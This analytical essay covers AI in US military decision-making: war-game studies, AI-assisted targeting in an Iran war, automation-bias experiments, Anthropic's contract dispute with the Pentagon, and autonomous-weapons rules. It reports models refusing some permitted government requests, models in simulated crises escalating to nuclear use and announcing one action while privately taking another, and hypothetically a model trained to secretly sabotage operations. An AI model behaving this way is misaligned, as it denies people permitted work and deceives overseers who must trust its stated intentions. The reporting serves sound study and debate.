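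AI may also leave advisers less time to oppose a war. If staff need three days to write up the president's options, an adviser who opposes the war can use that time to call a senator or ask for more evidence. If a model drafts the options in an hour, the president could hold the meeting that afternoon. He could still wait, but he may feel pressed to act sooner if he thinks his rival is also using AI to move faster.

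Erskine and Miller worry most that leaders will defer to AI. People already tend to trust a computer's answers, and text from a language model reads as if its writer had carefully weighed the evidence. Erskine and Miller also claim that these models can't deliberate or exercise judgment at all, which many AI researchers would dispute. Their warning doesn't depend on that claim, because a leader can also rely too heavily on an adviser who reasons well.

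Senior officers don't seem ready to trust just any AI system. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features. But a survey can't show how the same officers would behave in a crisis when a president needed an answer.

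*AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) examines the just war principle that a war must have a reasonable prospect of success. A model might estimate a 70 percent chance that bombing will destroy a rival's missile sites. Even if that estimate is accurate, people still have to do the hardest part, which is deciding whether destroying the sites would count as success and whether it would be worth the deaths.

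### Language models in simulated crises

If leaders do ask models for advice, it matters whether the models tend to favor force. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis scenario to language models and national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. Payne (2026) summarizes both studies in *AI Arms and Influence* and reports a longer test.

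Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match what it had announced. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident, and didn't tell the other side.

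Each model played six games against each of its two rivals and one against a copy of itself. Counting both sides of that last game, each model has 14 results. The percentages Payne reports are therefore based on small samples.

| Model | Used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
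| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14, both after an accident |

Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions, but no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in one of six plays without a deadline and in all eight with one. A government that tested it only in crises without deadlines might have thought it cautious. But Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios could account for part of the difference.

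A war game can show that a model is capable of a certain behavior and, if researchers randomly vary one condition while keeping the rest the same, that the condition affects the behavior. We can't use it to estimate how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Payne's games had winners and losers, and his instructions gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable. One scenario included a statement that the opportunity might not come again. A model that used nuclear weapons under those instructions may have been playing its assigned role well. Human players also know that nobody will die, so comparing models with experts in the same scenario, as Lamparth did, gives better evidence of a lean towards force than comparing them with real leaders would.

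The models in these games also played leaders, not advisers. A president who gets aggressive advice from a model can reject the advice or ask for the best case against it. But a model that tends to recommend force could make peace politically harder for a dovish president, because if he stayed out of a war, a hawkish official could leak that the government's own system had recommended it.

### Choosing targets in the Iran war

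In the war with Iran, the documented uses of AI are in targeting. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude. The system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which summarizes reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian. It also recommended weapons, taking stockpiles into account, and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

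US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). These totals don't show how many of the targets AI found. Planners had probably listed many of Iran's bases years earlier, and AI may mostly have sped up the paperwork for those.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" but that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him and also reports that, before the war, an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003.

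That comparison is the clearest sign that AI can remove people from decisions about force. The analysts and planners who remain have less time for each target. Military lawyers may lose influence too if a program drafts the legal conclusion and they only have to sign it. Congress also loses time in practice, because a president can now hit 1,000 targets before his 48-hour report is due.

Faster targeting doesn't mean that a president will win. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In late November, nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces. If finding targets took a week, staff might have time to ask what destroying them would achieve.

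On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had been inside the base until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. US military investigators concluded that US forces had probably fired the missile. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had picked the target, but by mid-September the Department of Defense had not released its findings, Military Times reported.

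AI may not have caused the mistake. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that outdated intelligence compiled by people was blamed. But the school had its own website, so someone with a few minutes to check could have identified the building.

### The seconds left for each target

The time to check each target shrinks quickly when software proposes more targets and the staff stays the same. Suppose 20 officers each spend nine hours a day reviewing proposed targets, for a total of 180 hours, or 648,000 seconds, and each target gets one reviewer. Suppose also that 2 percent of proposals are wrong, and that officers catch fewer of the errors when they have less time per target. All the numbers are made up, including the share of errors that officers catch.

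| Targets proposed in a day | Time for each | Wrong proposals | Share caught | Mistaken approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21 minutes 36 seconds | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes 48 seconds | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| 5,000 | 2 minutes 10 seconds | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| 20,000 | 32 seconds | 400 | 5% | 380 |

Going from 500 targets to 5,000 multiplies the mistakes by 40, even though the software is just as accurate. To keep the original review time for each target, the military would need 200 officers instead of 20. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* describes a goal of sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe within an hour, which would give the same 20 officers 72 seconds for each object.

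A sensible staff would spend more time reviewing some targets than others. Officers could quickly approve a strike on a missile launcher in an empty desert and spend an hour reviewing one on a building in a town. Software could help them decide which targets need the longer review. But if its database still listed a school as part of a naval base, it might recommend the school for quick approval.

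Witnesses made a similar point on September 16, 2026, before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. According to Military Times, she said the person who makes the final decision often has too little time or information, or no real ability to challenge the recommendation. In the example above, the officers formally approve every target, but with 32 seconds for each, they mostly approve whatever the software proposes.

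The commission opened the hearing with a case from Iraq in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system that had only an image of armed men firing from a car might well have marked them as a threat. But Ellison was there in person, and an officer approving targets at a headquarters is not, with or without AI.

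Feldstein, who also testified, warned against blaming AI for every problem. AI can help people verify intelligence and notice changes in satellite images, such as a new wall between a school and a naval base. He wanted the department to collect data on whether its thousands of strikes had hit their intended targets. The department has become less able to do this. In May 2026 its inspector general found that its program for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that the program's senior committee had stopped meeting.

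### Whether officers defer to the machine

Critics often assume that a hurried officer will approve whatever the computer recommends, a mistake researchers call automation bias. The opposite mistake, rejecting a computer's good advice, is called algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were no older than 25 and had been to university.

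Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check AI advice themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI.

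Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of cases, which probably overstates their distrust of the AI. They counted 516 cases for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer would then have counted as rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

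Experienced personnel may be even more skeptical. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Explaining the algorithm's recommendations reduced that distrust and led personnel to evaluate them more thoughtfully.

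These results count against the idea that soldiers obey computers blindly. The most famous example of such obedience comes from early reports that Israeli officers in Gaza had only seconds to approve targets from a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

But conditions in a war could make deference more likely. In the West Point experiment, the advice was wrong about half the time, which gave careful participants a reason to doubt it. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these mistakes when automation is consistently very accurate. An officer who has watched a system get 300 targets right may not look hard at the next one. Commanders can also order their staff to trust the system, or demand so many targets that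 nobody has time to question it, and better training for the officers wouldn't solve that.

### Authority given in advance

A president or commander can also decide beforehand when a machine may use force. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes some newer weapons whose operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area in which the weapon may search and attack. Such a decision may affect only one strike during a war, but it could start the fighting between countries at peace. Erskine and Miller's examples are autonomous underwater vehicles whose encounters escalate and automated responses to cyberattacks.

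Imagine that in March a president authorizes underwater drones to sink any submarine that enters a certain zone and ignores a warning. In September, during peace talks, a foreign submarine with a broken radio drifts into the zone, and the drones sink it within minutes. A human crew might have recognized that the submarine was in trouble and held fire. The president would certainly have wanted a call, but neither he nor his advisers get a chance to weigh facts that didn't exist in March.

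Congress could influence the outcome only if it heard about the rule beforehand, as with the software defending a power grid. It would then have months, far longer than in a crisis, to ask about broken radios and demand that the authority end whenever peace talks begin. But the president may want to keep the zone secret.

There is also a serious argument for deliberately delegating the decision to a machine, because a threat to retaliate is more believable if the person making it can't back down. War on the Rocks discusses a "little black box," imagined by the strategist Thomas Schelling, that would launch weapons automatically if an enemy crossed a line. The more automatic the response, the less reason the enemy has to test it. But the device deters by removing everyone's chance to refuse, so nobody could stop it after a false alarm.

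Governments have mostly rejected letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi of China agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use these weapons. Erskine and Miller point out that such pledges still allow AI to shape the information those people receive. A president with ten minutes to respond to a computer's warning of incoming missiles makes the decision himself, but he has few ways to check the warning.

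### Vasili Arkhipov and the case for keeping people

A leader who needs many people to carry out an attack has a reason to avoid orders they would find outrageous. Suppose each person has a one in a thousand chance of objecting in a way that stops the attack. If 2,000 people decide independently, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent, compared with about 2 percent for 20 people.

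The calculation overstates the loss. Most of the 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting operation were probably support staff who saw only a small part of the work and had little occasion to object. Members of a military also don't decide independently, because they share training and watch one another. But a president can still choose 20 people for their loyalty much more easily than 2,000.

Vasili Arkhipov is the best-known example of a person whose objection mattered. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, US warships surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice explosives to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow, and the heat and foul air on board had exhausted the crew. In the popular version of the story, the captain and the political officer wanted to fire the torpedo, but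 the rules also required Arkhipov's consent, and he refused.

Much of this comes from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, who told his story decades later. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, angrily ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, then calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer. He did not describe a formal veto. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky came close to firing. It is also unclear whether firing required Arkhipov's consent, since he was the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade and happened to be traveling on that boat. Arkhipov himself said the danger came after the submarine surfaced, when low-flying US aircraft fired near it and Savitsky could have taken this for an attack.

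The disagreement affects what governments should learn from the case. If a rule stopped the launch, officials can copy it by requiring three people to approve an attack. If Savitsky calmed down because a senior colleague he respected was standing next to him, three strangers pressing approval buttons wouldn't have the same effect. The danger also came from a person. A machine programmed to fire only on a signal from Moscow would not have moved toward launching the torpedo. However, one programmed to fire in response to nearby explosions might have started a nuclear war.

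People have also escalated because of their own errors, in one case despite correct information from a machine. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In August 1964, Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes after sailors in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a torpedo attack that almost certainly never happened.

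Faulty human intelligence has misled leaders too. Before the invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and Colin Powell repeated it to the United Nations. AI might have caught the contradictions in his story, but it might also have treated ten reports based on his word as ten separate sources. Some government analysts disputed other parts of the case against Iraq, including the claim that it was rebuilding its nuclear program, but their objections didn't stop the war.

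*Prediction and Judgment*, an article in International Security, argues that AI will make people more important in war, because good data and clear judgment become more valuable as machine predictions become easier to produce. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* adds that machines can replace people when a problem is well defined and relevant data is plentiful, which is rare in military affairs. This is convincing for rare decisions such as going to war, but less so for targeting, where 20 people using Maven have already done the work of 2,000.

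The argument is also about what militaries need to use AI well, and a government in a hurry may dismiss people it needs. The new experts may also object less effectively than the staff they replace. A specialist who checks a model's training data may know why a list of targets is unreliable, but she may work for a contractor, hundreds of miles from a commander who doesn't know her.

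## AI companies that set terms on military use

The people who best understand why an AI model fails often work for the company that built it, and that company can refuse to sell the model for uses it considers unsafe. In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, refused to let the Department of Defense use its models for two purposes. The department banned the company from its supply chain in response. The dispute is a good test of whether a supplier can restrain a president the way a legislator or a general can.

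### What the contract allowed

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a mostly undisputed history. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the department later adopted Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

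Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed the department to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these bans, because it couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model the department had already installed.

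In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. Better models could eventually be reliable enough, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

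Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

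Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote that they were "very close".

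### The Maduro raid and an unnamed operation

The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper *Adevărul*, attributes this claim to Al Jazeera and doesn't describe what Claude did. Claude could have helped plan the attack or merely summarized documents, and we would learn much about AI and the use of force only in the first case.

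According to the court record, Michael also complained in his memo justifying the designation that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "during a time of active military operations". He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to one of the department's software vendors. The operation may have been the Maduro raid, but Lin's order doesn't name it. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

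The judges in Anthropic's other lawsuit apparently had a different account. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The two accounts may concern different events, and neither describes the company delaying or stopping an operation.

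### Who should decide what is allowed

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The principle behind the accusation is sound. Voters choose the president and Congress, and both can lose their jobs over a bad war. If Congress wants to ban autonomous weapons or AI surveillance, it can pass a law. A company that sets the same limit by contract makes public policy without a public vote, and its next chief executive could drop the limit.

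Thayer (2026) makes a more practical version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks an essential AI supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses.

The weak point in this argument is the word "lawful", because the president's own lawyers usually decide which military actions are lawful, as they did with the boat strikes. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" therefore permits nearly anything those lawyers approve. The department was asking Anthropic to trust the executive branch's reading of the law, though that doesn't give a company the right to decide what is lawful instead.

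### Whether a supplier could fail troops in combat

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The department tests each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic can't update an installed model the way a company updates ordinary software.

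Michael says that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. A commander with missiles ten minutes away can't wait for the company to answer. Allowing exceptions by phone is still more flexible than a ban with no exceptions, but it would be useless in the emergencies when the department would most want one.

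The other worry is that Claude's training might lead it to refuse a request that the contract allowed. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An unexpected refusal could still lead to deaths in combat, and no set of tests can cover every request. But other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The department would need thorough testing and a backup whichever company it chose.

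In November 2026 Michael told CNBC that Anthropic barred the use of Claude for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a news article. Lin, however, found that Anthropic had insisted on only two bans. The military also used the company's models to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, which suggests that the terms allowed a good deal of battlefield work.

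### Refusal and retaliation

Anthropic argues that it may decline uses it judges unsafe and that the government may not punish it for saying why. Amodei acknowledged that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he offered to help it move to another supplier. The ban on autonomous warfare resembles a company's refusal to certify an aircraft engine above a certain altitude, which is not an attempt to command the air force. The surveillance ban is harder to defend on engineering grounds, because Amodei objected partly that such uses of AI could undermine democratic values, and companies have no special expertise in democratic values.

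Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond before the ban. Hegseth had complained of a "master class in arrogance", and Michael had written in a memo that Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" was one reason it had become a greater risk. After the ban, the government discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

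On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 against Anthropic in a case about a parallel designation under another law. The table draws on Lin's order and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
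| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Reason the court gave for the ban | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Effect | Blocks the broader ban | Lets the department exclude Claude from its contracts |

The laws' definitions explain why a company with no hostile intent could lose one case and win the other, although Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought both laws required malicious intent. The definitions don't explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. The courts may have disagreed partly because Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which attacked the company's politics, while the appeals court was reviewing a narrower procurement order.

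Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

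### What other developers accepted

On January 9, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A developer that signed a new contract after that would have had to accept the language or negotiate an exception. Hegseth later told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power".

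OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed to "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost the government's business to OpenAI. Lin's order quotes the memo but doesn't reproduce OpenAI's contract.

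A safety layer is usually software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. If OpenAI's works that way and the department can't turn it off, it could restrain the military more than Anthropic's bans did, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. If the department can turn it off or get around it, Amodei's description may be fair.

Employees of AI companies don't always agree with the terms their employers accept. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

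### A supplier compared with a legislator and a general

| | Supplier | Legislator | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Knows the model's weaknesses but may not see how the military uses it | Gets briefings and can question officials | Sees war plans and results |
| Power to withhold | Can refuse new contracts and models | Can refuse votes, money and confirmations | Can refuse an endorsement but not a lawful order |
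| Legitimacy | Answers to owners and customers | Answers to voters | Answers to elected civilians |
| Ease of replacement | Takes months, if a rival's model is good enough | Only voters can do it, in most cases | The president can do it at once |

Anthropic's terms were hard to enforce because the company lacked information about how the department used Claude. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak, a contractor or a news report. Its bans depended on the department's lawyers and officers choosing to honor the contract.

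The company also could not withhold Claude quickly enough to affect the war with Iran. The United States attacked the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and the first round of fighting ended 38 days later. The phase-out period was six months, so the military could keep using Claude throughout that round. A supplier that refuses to sell a new model might have more influence over a war that is still being planned, but only if the president needs that model.

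Competition weakens a supplier further. If four companies make good enough models and each has an even chance of refusing a certain use, the chance that all four refuse is about 6 percent. If the government's treatment of Anthropic cuts each company's chance to one in four, the chance that all refuse falls below half a percent. A company with a much better model than its rivals would have more leverage, but the government would also have more reason to force it to cooperate.

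Even if Anthropic's terms had been fully effective, they wouldn't have stopped a president from starting a war. He could still have sent bombers and missiles, and officers could have used Claude to find targets as long as people decided whether to kill. The ban on autonomous warfare would have limited how he fought and kept some people in a position to object. The ban meets the definition of a constraint only if he would otherwise have used Claude in autonomous weapons, and the court record doesn't show that he would have.

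Anthropic's conduct was more legitimate than Hegseth's accusation suggests. Anthropic stated its terms openly, like an officer who dissents without obstructing, and Trump overruled them by ordering the government to stop using its products. A company that secretly trained its model to sabotage attacks would obstruct him, because he couldn't overrule sabotage he didn't know about.

People who welcome Anthropic's bans should still be wary of relying on suppliers to limit military use. A company with large sales in China could refuse to let the military use its model to defend Taiwan. It could say it was refusing for reasons of conscience, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it wanted to protect civilians or keep its Chinese customers.

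Anthropic probably had more influence by speaking publicly than by withholding anything. Most legislators don't read AI contracts, and they learned from the dispute that the department wanted no company limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance beyond those already in law. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse, and the dispute prompted bills in Congress. A supplier can create political trouble for the government by revealing information in this way, but it needs elites with formal power to act on the warning.

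Anthropic's punishment may discourage other companies from giving similar warnings. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and Trump's November order on contractors adds to the pressure to keep quiet. But Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, according to Adevărul, so other developers can see that a company may survive a fight with the department. Lin's injunction had protected Anthropic from the broadest ban, and the company has a large civilian business. A small company that sells mainly to the military would have much more to lose by refusing the department.

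## Laws on human judgment and oversight of military AI

Anthropic and the Department of Defense fought over uses of AI that no statute clearly bans. If a company accepts "all lawful uses", the only limits left are the law and the department's own rules. The department wrote the main US rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, and can change it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It dealt mainly with accidents. The Federation of American Scientists quoted its aim of reducing failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things nobody meant to hit. The directive listed possible causes such as coding errors, lost communications and enemy hacking. Emmons (2023) reported in *Defense Department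 Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive* that the department reissued the directive in January 2023 and added a working group on autonomous weapons.

The directive lets the department build a weapon that picks its own targets, without a person approving every shot, if senior officials approve the weapon twice. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it. Before the military fields the weapon, the officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. They look for evidence that it works in realistic conditions and that its operators understand it. It must also attack only within the area and time its commander intended, and break off or ask an operator if it can't. The deputy secretary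 can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

Many weapons are exempt from the reviews, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If a pilot fires a missile at a warship 100 miles away and the missile finds the ship with its own radar, the department treats it as semi-autonomous as long as crews follow procedures that make the chosen ship the likely target. The same missile fired into a crowded strait without those procedures would behave much like an autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

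The directive leaves a bigger gap in its coverage of decision-support software. A person formally approves each target that Maven proposes, so the directive's reviews of autonomous weapons don't apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat a software-run kill chain, the steps from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system in its own right. That makes sense given how little time officers may have to check each target. But the rule would need a threshold for which software to review, because a few senior officials can't personally review every program that sorts images.

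### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have said that what is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, and they don't interpret the requirement as demanding manual control. A commander can exercise judgment hours before an attack by deciding where to send a weapon and what it may hit.

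The directive doesn't settle how much human judgment is enough. A commander who has just watched live video of an empty valley might release a drone to hunt for missile launchers across four square miles of it for ten minutes. Another commander, working from a month-old map, might let a drone search 4,000 square miles for a week. Both would have exercised human judgment, but it is unclear whether the second would have exercised enough to comply. The directive also leaves open how much a commander must understand about the software and whether he must be able to call the drone back.

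Some flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's crew with 15 seconds to stop a missile can't deliberate like an officer choosing which building in a town to strike. But the department could write different rules for those two cases. Instead, its own lawyers and reviewers decide what the standard means, much as the president's lawyers decide what counts as "hostilities".

### Changing the rules without a vote

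Emil Michael, the department's research chief, said in May 2026 that the directive needed updating. On June 5 Trump ordered an update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, and told him to review the directive every year after that. By early December the department had apparently not announced a new version.

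Trump's memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the update might contain. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where "controllability" means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not mention human judgment over the use of force, so the department could keep that standard, define it more closely or drop it, and still claim to have followed the memorandum. A yearly review is sensible when AI is changing so fast, but it also gives officials who want looser rules a regular opportunity to push for them.

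A defense secretary can replace a directive by signing a new one, but replacing a statute requires Congress to pass another and the president to sign it, or Congress to override his veto. A 2023 law requires the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, though the new policy may already be in force by then.

A president can easily undo a policy. One sentence in the June memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with its accompanying guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI in ways that removed people from actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Nothing suggests that Trump wants AI to launch nuclear weapons, but this written rule against it lasted less than two years.

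In April, the department also revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes a future move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says faster warfare and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It warns of serious moral dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own. That may be true of today's systems, and it doesn't contradict the passage on autonomy, which is about future ones.

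### What the Senate committee would put into law

On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which would turn much of the directive into law. The AI sections mostly follow a bill that two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced two days earlier. They also include substantial parts of a bill by Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted this language into the main text, so it has some support in both parties.

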